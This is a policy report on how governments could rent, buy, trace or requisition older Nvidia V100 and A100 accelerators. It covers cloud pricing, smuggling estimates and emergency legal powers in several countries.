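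The catalogue gives network speeds, which matter for training large models. Amazon's A100 server has a 400-gigabit connection to other servers. Shared among eight chips, that is about 6 gigabytes a second each, around a hundredth of the speed between chips on the same board. Amazon's top two V100 servers both have eight chips, but the better one has a 100-gigabit connection, while the other has only 25 gigabits and lacks the special network adapter that Amazon provides for clusters.

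Fast connections are only useful if the servers are close together. When AWS launched its A100 servers, it said customers could assemble clusters of 4,000 or more GPUs on demand. The catalogue doesn't show how many of those GPUs are free now, or whether the free ones are on the same network.

### Renting 10,000 A100s for 90 days

Suppose a government wants 10,000 A100s for 90 days. That is 1,250 of Amazon's servers and

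10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million GPU-hours.

At Amazon's on-demand price in Virginia, the bill is $59 million, roughly half what the chips would have cost new. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, which works out to $59 million in a little over ten hours.

Cost is therefore not much of an obstacle for most governments, although it can vary widely by location. The same order would cost $96 million in Amazon's most expensive region, and a government that insists on chips inside its own borders may have to pay close to that.

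Commitment discounts don't help with a 90-day job. The one-year rate is 37% lower than the on-demand rate, but the government would have to pay for the whole year, which comes to $152 million.

At July's average price in Virginia, spot servers would cut the bill to $40 million, though an order this big would probably push the price up. Amazon could also take servers back in the middle of the job. Holori gives an interruption rate of 15 to 20%, which Amazon calculates over a month, so a job using 1,250 servers would lose six to eight a day. In a typical large training run, losing one server stops the rest until the run restarts from its last saved copy, so spot servers are better suited to many small, separate jobs.

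A government could also rent V100s. It would need about 25,000 to match the peak arithmetic of 10,000 A100s. Renting them for 90 days would cost $21 million at November's spot price in Virginia, or $210 million on demand, which would be hard to justify. There is no public evidence that Amazon still has 25,000 V100s, let alone that many idle.

The harder problem is finding enough free chips in one place. If Epoch's purchase shares are right, Amazon bought about 72,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, so an order for 10,000 would take about one in seven. The chips are spread over 15 regions, and clouds plan capacity to avoid leaving many machines idle. Amazon could probably fill the order only by moving other customers or by giving the government several smaller clusters.

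### What the provider would notice

A government could not rent 1,250 servers anonymously. Cloud companies limit how many machines of each type an account can run, and customers have to ask for more. Microsoft, for example, tells customers leaving its V100 machines to request a quota for the replacement first. An order for 1,250 servers would go through the provider's sales staff, who would want to know who was paying.

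The name on the account could still be misleading. A ministry can rent through a contractor, a university or a company set up for the purpose, and a routine identity check would then confirm only that the intermediary exists. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American clouds to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that train very large models. Because the proposal covers foreign customers, it would do little to reveal the US government's own rentals.

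While a job runs, the provider can see which chips the customer is using, for how long, and how much data passes between the servers. A large training run is hard to mistake for ordinary business use because hundreds of servers work at full power for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals. The provider may not know what the model is for. But the H100 was the first Nvidia chip with the company's protection against operators reading a customer's data, so customers using V100s and A100s are less protected if the provider decides to look.

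Splitting the order would make it less conspicuous. If 20 contractors each rented 500 A100s from a different company, no provider would see anything unusual. But the government would then have 20 small clusters connected only by ordinary long-distance links. To get one large cluster, it has to put the servers on the same network, where a single operator can see all of them.

### Foreign-owned clouds on home soil

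How much secrecy a government can expect also depends on who owns the data center. In South Korea, the domestic companies SK Telecom, Kakao and KT have at least 3,024 A100s on record, and Amazon rents out A100s in Seoul. If the South Korean government rented from the domestic companies, most of the staff who knew about it would be in the country and subject to its laws, so the government could order them to keep quiet.

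A customer renting Amazon's chips would have an account with an American company. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a 2018 US law lets American investigators demand data from US companies wherever it is stored, and that China's intelligence law may have a similar reach. The US government could also tell Amazon to end the contract. If the United States wanted to help, an inspector from a treaty body would be more likely to learn about this rental than about one from SK Telecom.

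Most governments that rent from a big cloud within their own borders are renting from a foreign company. All six providers in the 2023 census were American or Chinese, so every region they had outside the United States, China and Hong Kong was foreign-owned. Microsoft's regions in China are a special case, because a Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates them with Microsoft's technology.

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about this. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reviewed offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they can increase domestic control over hardware and data. But a foreign company that still supplies the software updates and spare parts can withhold them, making the machines hard to run.

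Host governments can also require foreign clouds to report what hardware they have. Norway now requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. If such a register also recorded chip models and quantities, it would provide the numbers missing from the catalogues.

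## Resale, repair and smuggling

When a cloud company retires its V100s or A100s, someone else may buy them, but first-sale records and cloud catalogues do not show who. There appears to be no public count of resold accelerators. The evidence consists of asking prices, customs entries, court cases and interviews with traders, and much of it concerns newer chips.

### Who sells and who shreds

Firms that clear out data centers supply part of the second-hand market. One such firm, Exit Technologies, pays owners cash for retired hardware and resells 80-gigabyte A100s, with or without the server, according to its sales page, *Buy Used A100 80G For less*. Parts dealers then sell to smaller customers. The V100 in Lon.TV's *The Cheapest 32GB Nvidia GPU You Can Buy for Local AI* came out of a data center, and the reviewer bought it from a dealer that also sells them on Amazon. That chip has had at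 least three owners, and Nvidia's records would list at most the first.

Ideally, each group of buyers absorbs one generation of chips before the next arrives, according to *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. When new chips arrive faster than that, used prices can fall within reach of people who could never have afforded them new. This has happened with the V100, which hobbyists now buy to run AI models at home, but not with the A100.

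Owners rarely explain why they sell old accelerators or have them shredded, as Oak Ridge did with its Titan GPUs. They don't need to shred GPUs to protect data, so the choice probably depends on price. Eight V100 modules might bring in $800, which barely covers the cost of removing, testing and shipping them, while eight A100s are still worth many thousands of dollars. If owners do decide based on price, they have shredded a larger share of their V100s than of their A100s.

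### What used chips cost

Hashrate Index (2026) calls the A100 one of the most actively traded data-center GPUs on the second-hand market. But it warns that public prices mix dealers' offers with refurbished stock and that private deals can be much cheaper. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) gives a similar warning about figures collected for the third quarter.

| Item | Date of listing or report | Asking price |
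|---|---|---|
| A100 card, 80 GB | Early 2026 | up to $18,900 |
| A100 card, 40 GB, refurbished | Early 2026 | $7,800 |
| A100 card, used, on eBay (one Reddit user's estimate) | September 2026 | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| Board with eight A100 modules, used, on eBay | Early 2026 | $14,500 |
| V100, 32 GB | September 2026 | about $650 |
| V100 module, 16 GB | May 2026 | about $100 |

On a board with all eight modules working, each module cost about $1,800, less than a quarter of the price of a refurbished card. Fewer people want a board than a card, because a board works only in a server designed for it.

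These prices don't support the most optimistic claims about resale value. Big Data Supply's *Selling AI GPUs* says used A100s keep 60 to 80% of their purchase price. If the chip cost about $10,000 new, the refurbished card fits that range, but the modules on the eBay board would have kept only 18%. Big Data Supply buys used equipment, so it has a reason to persuade owners to sell now.

Asking prices show that A100s are available but not how many, because a dealer can leave the same advertisement up after selling one card or a thousand. A card may also stay listed for months at a price nobody will pay.

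### Server modules in home computers

Small companies sell adapters that let a V100 module plug into an ordinary expansion slot instead of the server board it was made for. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (2026) covers a hobbyist who bought a 16-gigabyte module for about $100 and an adapter for another $100, which together cost much less than a V100 card. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* reports that the same project also needed a 3D-printed cooling part, because the module was designed for a server with its own airflow.

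At November's spot price of 39 cents an hour, Amazon would earn about $100 by renting out one V100 for 11 days. The rental price also covers the server, electricity and building, but the comparison still shows how little the bare module is worth.

The adapter does not restore the module's fast links to other chips, so a converted module suits small models and small training jobs. The bigger effect for inspectors is that adapters help disperse the chips. A rack of V100s in a data center belongs to one company and draws enough power to be noticed. Once converted and resold, the same chips could be in forty homes, where no inspector would look and where they would pose little risk unless someone collected them again.

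### How many chips smugglers took to China

The export controls of October 2022 cover the A100 but not the V100, so some of the second-hand trade in A100s is illegal. Two widely used estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken to China cover all controlled chips, not only A100s.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the scale of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), concludes that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 chips to China in 2024. Its median estimate is about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

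The main part of their model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. They assume 38 to 150 sellers and 17 to 1,000 chips per seller each month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips, which gives

75 × 130 × 12 ≈ 117,000 chips a year.

The evidence behind both ranges is thin. The number of sellers comes mostly from a *Wall Street Journal* report that found about 70 and confirmed 25. The sales figures come from a few anonymous traders who spoke to journalists and may have exaggerated.

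Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering servers reported an average of 1,200 GPUs and those offering cards reported an average of 400. If every seller had average stock, the total would be about 100,000. CNAS treats this mainly as evidence that a market exists, since some listings are probably fake and the largest deals never appear online.

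The second estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averages two calculations. One uses the CNAS method, with the same weaknesses, and gives about 700,000. The other starts from allegations in court cases and press investigations that include a quantity, which add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents.

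A rough version of that second calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from. Epoch allows for the possibility that some of the chips never reached China, especially in the two largest cases, and for errors in the reporting. Taking the middle of its assumptions leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then assumes that investigators and journalists have discovered between 10 and 80% of all smuggling, with a median of 25%:

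150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000

150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5 million.

Epoch's full model gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the discovery rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch based its estimate of the rate partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered.

### The two largest cases involve newer chips

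Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in those allegations. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors put the scheme at $2.5 billion but specifically described only $510 million of servers as having reached China. A Supermicro co-founder pleaded not guilty. A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The company itself is not a defendant.

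Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro servers held 80,000 chips with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s. An A100 has a third of the computing power of an H100, so few of the chips can have been A100s.

The other case is a press allegation about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the missing 50,000 could have been in storage or in transit, so Epoch's model allows for any share of them, from none to all, having gone to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Epoch thinks about 80% of the missing chips were B200s, which are two generations newer than the A100.

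### How many were A100s

Both estimates assume a mix of chips for 2024. Epoch has about 83% of the smuggled chips coming from the H100's generation and CNAS about 67%, with A100s making up the rest. Applying those shares to each model's central count gives

17% of 169,000 ≈ 29,000 A100s

33% of 136,000 ≈ 45,000 A100s.

That is about 2 to 3% of the 1.7 million A100s and A800s ever sold. The 2025 figure was probably lower, because Epoch splits that year's chips roughly evenly between the H100's generation and the next one, which leaves few, if any, A100s.

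The A100s that anyone has documented individually are far fewer:

| Type of evidence | A100s with a stated quantity | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| US court case | 400 | Particular shipments, if the charges are proved |
| Journalists' interviews with two sellers | 66 | That the sellers said they handled the chips |
| Customs entries | 24, plus one baseboard | A declared shipment, if the description is true |
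| Chinese procurement contract | 4 | That a named institute agreed to buy them |
| CNAS and Epoch models, 2024 | 29,000 to 45,000 | A rough order of magnitude |

In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people who, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments of H100s and H200s. The 400-chip figure is an allegation unless a court convicts the defendants or accepts guilty pleas.

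The customs entries come from All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates using public records. It found shipments of eight and 16 A100s from Vietnam to a Hong Kong company in 2024, and one "A100 GPU baseboard" sent from Malaysia to a company in Chengdu in early 2025. A baseboard is normally the circuit board that holds modules, so that shipment could have included as many as eight chips, or none, although the group describes it as a single card.

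The same trade data show Nvidia's Singapore branch supplying A100s to Vietnam and India in 2024. Epoch's sales model has no A100s for that year, perhaps because the amounts were small enough to round to zero. A smuggled A100 from that period could therefore have been new or used.

C4ADS found 50 shipments of this kind between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. Even if all of that had been spent on A100s at $10,000 each, it would have bought only 1,340 chips.

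Procurement records identify the buyer, which customs data often can't do. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that four A100s went to a state-owned telecommunications institute and that a university in Shanghai was asking for two A800s. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records, some of which name A100s and A800s. A notice proves that the army wanted the chips, but not that they arrived or that they crossed the border after the ban.

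Companies in China lawfully bought between 240,000 and 360,000 A100s and A800s, several times more than smugglers are likely to have brought in. Reselling them inside the country is legal, so A100s on sale there may not have been smuggled. CNAS notes that the first press reports of smuggling, in 2023, mostly involved a few dozen A100s at a time, which the sellers could have stockpiled before export controls began in October 2022. Counting sellers therefore works better for estimating smuggled H100s, which went on sale after the controls began, than for A100s.

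### Scarcity and repairs in China

Prices show that the A100 shortage in China eased between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, vendors in Shenzhen asked $20,000 for an A100, double the usual price, according to Reuters as quoted by TechPowerUp. By 2024, Chinese data centers charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States (GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, citing the *Financial Times*).

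The chips have since become scarce again. An A100 server cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 yuan in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which cites the *Financial Times*. At about seven yuan to the dollar and eight chips per server, the price per chip rose from roughly $3,600 to as much as $10,700.

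Traders blame the US anti-smuggling crackdown, and Il Sole 24 Ore adds that Taiwan and Malaysia have tightened their checks. China is also blocking some legal imports. After Washington approved sales of the H200, Chinese customs officers were told to stop the chips at the border.

China has also reportedly restricted foreign chips in state-funded data centers, but this probably hasn't sent large amounts of older Nvidia hardware to the second-hand market. A large supply of used A100s should have held their price down, but it tripled while the price of servers with Nvidia's newer B300 only doubled. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attributes the B300's rise partly to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Some of that demand may have moved to the A100.

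High prices also make it worth paying a technician to repair a $10,000 chip, while a $100 V100 module is seldom worth more than its parts. Nvidia refuses to support or repair restricted chips in China, so owners depend on independent workshops, which reportedly handle banned GPUs regularly. The survival estimates earlier in this report assume that failed chips are never repaired, so they may understate how many A100s still work in China. The workshops could also be useful to an inspector, since each one handles chips from many owners.

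### Russia

The best-documented Russian case involves H100s. In 2024, Bloomberg used trade records to show that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported Nvidia chips to Russia. CNAS puts the total at nearly 9,000 chips worth $300 million over six months. Most of the hardware had come to India from Malaysia (Law 2024, *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia*), and Wccftech identifies it as Dell servers with H100s.

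Counted in H100-equivalents, the shipments would be about twice the number of A100s on record at Yandex and Sber combined (roughly 4,500), and they would have about six times the computing power. A register of legacy accelerators would therefore miss most of Russia's known AI hardware. The trade data contain no evidence that Russia has been importing used A100s in bulk.

### Buying up the second-hand market

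A government could also buy old chips from dealers instead of requisitioning them. To get 10,000 A100s, it could buy 1,250 boards for $18 million at the price of the eBay listing, or 10,000 refurbished cards for $78 million. Renting the same number from Amazon for 90 days costs $59 million. Buying boards therefore looks cheapest, provided the government can also find 1,250 servers that fit them.

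The government would probably have to pay more than the listed price. Nobody knows how many A100s come up for sale, but if 5% of the estimated 940,000 survivors changed hands each year, the market would be about 3,900 chips a month. It would have to buy every chip sold for two and a half months. Prices in China tripled when supply shrank, and a buyer that large could have a similar effect elsewhere.

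V100s are cheaper but have a smaller market. The 25,000 modules needed to match 10,000 A100s would cost $2.5 million at $100 each. Hackaday expected a single video to raise prices by attracting other hobbyists, so an order for 25,000 would almost certainly be noticed. Most of the modules would also come without servers, and if the government used adapters instead, it would have thousands of slow machines rather than a training cluster.

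Sellers also notice large orders for new hardware. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people whom US authorities accuse of trying to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. But those checks exist to enforce export controls, so they wouldn't apply to a government buying used A100s from dealers in its own country, particularly if it spread the purchases over many dealers and several years.

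Customs data may reveal chips that cross a border. Taiwan exported almost $2 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in March 2025, more than three times the February figure, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Analysts noticed that jump, though much of it could have been for legitimate data centers. An extra $78 million of used A100s would have added only 4% to that month's trade and gone unnoticed among the newer chips. The same shipment would be much easier to spot in a country that normally imports few GPUs.

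### How resale breaks the trail

An inspector who starts from Nvidia's sales records has to follow each chip through every later sale. If four out of five sellers could name their buyer, the inspector could trace 80% of chips after one resale, 64% after two and 51% after three. Records for V100s are probably worse than that, because the first sales are up to nine years old and some of the dealers may have closed.

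Epoch AI bases its ownership data on first sales, so the data would still count the 400 A100s in the US court case as belonging to their original buyer.

As a partial remedy, CNAS proposes that owners notify the US agency that enforces export controls whenever more than 100 controlled chips or servers move to a foreign location or a foreign owner within three months, and list the serial numbers. This rule should have covered the 400 A100s if the sellers had been honest, but the shipments of eight and 16 chips from Vietnam would have fallen below the threshold. It would also leave out V100s and sales between two American owners. To trace those, an inspector would have to start by asking disposal firms and parts dealers for their invoices.

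## Legal powers and state programmes for taking or pooling hardware

A government that finds buying or renting too slow may be able to order owners to hand over their accelerators. No public record shows a country doing this with AI chips. The evidence comes from statutes that define what governments may take and from past orders involving ventilators, masks, steel mills and a chipmaker.

### Priority orders in the United States

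The main American statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the two powers in Title I. A priority order puts the government at the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Allocation is a much broader power that lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on almost any conditions. The Defense Department gives priority ratings to roughly 300,000 orders a year, but presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War.

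Cloud companies are the easiest targets for a priority order because they already rent out A100s. If the Pentagon placed a priority order with Amazon for 1,250 servers, Amazon would have to fill it before serving its other customers. Those customers couldn't win damages, because the DPA protects companies that break contracts to obey an order. A company that willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, about the price of one new A100, and its managers risk up to a year in prison.

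A bank that uses A100s to detect fraud doesn't sell computing time, and the regulations Rozenshtein cites normally let a company reject a priority order for "a service not performed". The Commerce Department can override this, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that the act doesn't clearly allow the government to demand products a company doesn't usually supply. The best-established American power therefore works much better on the fleets that are already easiest to find than on chips in banks, universities and oil companies.

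Allocation could apply to some of those chips. The act's definition of "facilities" includes buildings and services connected with their use, which arguably covers a corporate data center. It excludes farms, places of worship and private homes, so an order allocating facilities would not cover a V100 in a hobbyist's home.

To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without appreciable hardship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The V100 would be hard to call scarce when a module sells for $100. The government would do better to argue that AI computing power as a whole is scarce.

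Title I may also lapse soon. The U.S. Congress moved the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap spending act, which the president signed on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Taxpayers for Common Sense lists earlier lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The first included the Gulf War, when the government used other statutes to give military orders priority. Companies' protection from damages claims is one of the few provisions without an expiry date, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

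In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would be a modest limit, because presidents declare national emergencies readily and dozens are in force.

Another part of the act, Title VII, lets the government demand information, and for old chips it may be the most useful part. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report large computing clusters, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Biden's threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second in one data center, and an A100 manages 6.24 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits:

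10²⁰ ÷ (6.24 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 160,000 A100s.

The order's reporting threshold was ten times the size of Meta's 16,000-chip cluster, the largest on record, so the order would not have applied to any known A100 cluster. A president who wanted a census of A100s could set the threshold at a hundred chips. The act keeps companies' answers confidential by default, so the government could conduct the census without publishing it.

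### Seizure and compensation

The original DPA also let the president take equipment outright if the need was immediate and the government had tried every other way of getting it on fair terms. That power was in Title II, which lapsed on 30 June 1953 (Nicastro 2024, testimony to Congress) and has not been restored.

In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He did not use Title II, which his lawyers considered too slow. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

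A president who wanted to seize A100s today would need another statute, and the available ones are poorly suited to this. The Selective Service Act lets the president order military goods from any plant able to make them and take over the plant if the owner refuses, but a data center makes no goods in the usual sense. The Communications Act allows the government to take control of wire communication facilities in a war or under threat of one, but it's unclear whether that includes a building full of accelerators. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to foreign property, so it might let the president freeze a Chinese company's cluster in California but not one owned by Microsoft.

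The US government would have to pay for any hardware it seized, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation". That usually means market value for a permanent taking, while for a temporary one courts start from the rent and may add more. After the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner was also owed compensation for customers lost in the meantime.

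The government might owe less for keeping old chips than for borrowing them. Renting 10,000 A100s from Amazon for 90 days costs $59 million, more than three times the price of buying the same number on used boards without servers.

### China's mobilization law

Chinese law gives the state much broader powers once it has declared a mobilization. The *National Defense Mobilization Law* of 2010 had a chapter on requisitioning civilian resources, and a revised law took effect on 1 October 2026, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The authorities can now requisition almost all civilian facilities, vehicles, premises and equipment, which clearly includes A800 servers in a Beijing data center. The only exemptions are personal necessities and the property of care institutions, according to Datenna's *What to know about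 China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026).

The revision may also have made it easier for the state to keep what it takes. In the National People's Congress' *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), the title of the requisition chapter mentions only requisition and compensation. Datenna gives the revised chapter's title as "Requisition, Expropriation, and Compensation". In Chinese law, requisition normally means temporary use and expropriation means a transfer of ownership. China's general defense law already allowed both.

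China's grounds for mobilization are broad. CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* quotes the revised definition, which includes threats to the country's "development interests" as well as its sovereignty and territory. Under the 2010 law, the legislature's standing committee decided on mobilization and the president announced it, according to the Library of Congress (2010). If there was a direct threat, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission could act before the committee decided, as long as they reported to it at the same time.

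Thorne (2024) testified to a US congressional commission that the armed forces draft a request and submit it to the government, whose specialized offices coordinate and issue orders to the owners. Civilian officials therefore have to know who the owners are. They can find out in peacetime through the statistical surveys of mobilization capacity that the law provides for, and the 2026 revision clarifies the duties of those surveyed.

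Owners in China get less compensation than they would in the United States. Thorne reports that the state compensates them if it damages the property, alters it permanently or causes other direct economic harm. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) also promises fair compensation for "direct economic losses". If the state took 10,000 A100s and returned them undamaged after 90 days, their owner would have lost about $16 million in rent at the 2024 Chinese price of $6 an hour for eight chips. It isn't clear that lost rent counts as a direct loss.

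Chinese military writers have begun to treat civilian technology as part of this system. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* quotes a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, which argues that civilian technology and infrastructure can be integrated directly into the combat system. An earlier *PLA Daily* article describes using large AI models to speed up mobilization. Neither passage mentions taking accelerators. Hoffman concludes that the law treats AI models as assets the state can mobilize. The same reasoning applies to the chips they run on, but that is an inference from general language.

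### Britain and France

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations that requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". This wording is harsher than anything in the American or French law, though owners could still challenge uncompensated confiscation on human rights grounds. The conditions for using the power are much stricter, however. An emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security, and the need for the regulations must be urgent. Wanting more computing power for a secret training run would not meet these conditions. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

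In a military crisis, Britain can requisition property under the older royal prerogative. The government issued an order to requisition merchant ships two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and took the liners *Canberra* and *QE2* to carry troops.

France reformed its requisition law in August 2023, replacing a patchwork of rules, some of which dated from the nineteenth century. The government can now requisition by decree any people, goods or services it needs to respond to a "current or foreseeable" threat to essential national activities, the population, the territory or the institutions of the Republic. The law also covers France's international defense commitments. Because a threat need only be foreseeable, this is the easiest of the European powers to use early.

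| Power | Trigger | What the state may take | Compensation | Publicity | Room for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, DPA Title I | President judges it necessary for national defense; further findings for civilian markets | Priority service; allocation of materials, services and facilities, but not ownership | Contract price; Fifth Amendment if it amounts to a taking | No general duty to announce a single order | Considerable for a classified contract with one company |
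| China, mobilization law as revised in 2026 | Threat to sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests | Almost any civilian equipment or premises | Direct losses | President announces mobilization | Considerable for single orders once mobilization begins |
| United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act | Emergency threatening serious damage | Any property | "With or without" | Regulations go before Parliament | Little |
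| France, 2023 requisition law | Current or foreseeable threat | People, goods and services | Direct material losses | Decree, normally published | Limited |

### How governments have used such powers

Governments often compel companies that have already begun to cooperate. On 27 March 2020, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which the company was already preparing to build. Twelve days later, GM had a contract for 30,000 ventilators worth about $490 million. The government got priority access to GM's output but did not take over its factory.

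Actual seizure has worked less smoothly, even in China. In February 2020, the city of Dali requisitioned a shipment of masks passing through on its way to the larger city of Chongqing. The order soon appeared online because Chongqing was waiting for the masks. Dali had to apologize and return what it could, and several officials lost their posts.

The closest precedent for AI chips comes from the Netherlands. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips and is owned by China's Wingtech. It did not take the company's shares or machines. A few days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Carmakers around the world began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order on 19 November. The government did not need a new law to intervene in a foreign-owned technology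 company, but China was able to respond with serious economic harm.

In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to open its models to unrestricted military use, and officials threatened to use the DPA as one way to force it to comply, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Lawfare reported that by Friday the government had apparently dropped that threat and chosen to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

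The dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Rozenshtein considers the legal question open because Claude without Anthropic's restrictions might count as a new product. An order for computing time would have a stronger legal basis than the one Hegseth threatened, because an hour on an A100 is the same product whoever buys it.

Rozenshtein also cites Baker's observation that simply having such a power can be enough to get a result. If a cloud company agrees to rent out 10,000 A100s because it expects an order otherwise, the public record will show at most an ordinary contract. Counting formal orders therefore understates how often governments use these laws.

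### Could a requisition stay secret?

Governments have secretly compelled technology companies before. From 2007, the United States made companies including Microsoft and Google hand over foreign users' communications under the PRISM program, which Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. In January 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups. The law barred Apple from disclosing the order, but the *Washington Post* reported it within weeks.

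Both orders concerned data, which a company can copy without its customers noticing. Requisitioning A100s that are in use is harder to hide. If a cloud company hands over 1,250 servers and the average tenant was using ten, it has to tell 125 customers that their machines are no longer available, though it could blame maintenance or a hardware failure for a while. Idle chips, which probably include many V100s, are much easier to take quietly.

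The number of owners matters even more. If each of *n* owners has a probability *p* of revealing the order, and their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them stay quiet is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each owner had a 1% chance of disclosing the secret, five hyperscalers would have a 95% chance of keeping it, but 200 smaller owners would have only a 13% chance. The 1% is illustrative, and the calculation treats leaks as independent, although one leak makes others more likely. Still, the difference explains why a government that wants secrecy would go to one large company even if smaller owners had more chips between them.

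Stock-exchange rules would require only some owners to disclose the loss of their hardware. The Nexperia order stayed out of the news for 12 days, until the Dutch government announced it and Wingtech reported it to the Shanghai stock exchange. Wingtech had little choice because Nexperia was a large part of its business. But a company only has to disclose what matters to its investors. $59 million is less than 0.01% of Amazon's yearly revenue, while losing 10,000 A100s would be a major event for a GPU cloud with annual sales of $100 million. American securities rules also let companies leave classified information out of their filings.

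An owner who is unhappy with the payment may sue. American courts can seal documents, and the government can ask them to keep state secrets out of a case, but judges, lawyers and clerks would still learn of the taking. The simplest way to avoid a lawsuit is to pay generously, which for old chips would cost very little relative to a defense budget.

Politicians can also generate publicity. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim condemned Hegseth's threat within a day of his meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The threat involved only one company, and the dispute was already public.

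China's system is better suited to secrecy. Article 10 of the *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), published in April, requires everyone involved in mobilization work to protect the state secrets they learn. Hoffman reports that under other articles, the authorities would manage communications platforms once mobilization begins. But mobilization is a public act, and foreign governments would take it as a sign of war. In peacetime, Chinese officials who wanted to obtain A800s quietly would be more likely to ask Alibaba or Tencent for them than to invoke the law.

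### Does scattered ownership protect the chips?

A state arguably doesn't need a list of owners before it requisitions hardware, because an order can apply to a whole class of property. In March 2020, France requisitioned stocks of protective masks from anyone in the supply chain. A similar decree for A100s would legally require every owner to come forward. Many would comply, because a business has little reason to risk prosecution over a few aging servers, especially if the state pays for them. Large owners couldn't plausibly claim to have none, since Nvidia, server makers and software suppliers have their own records.

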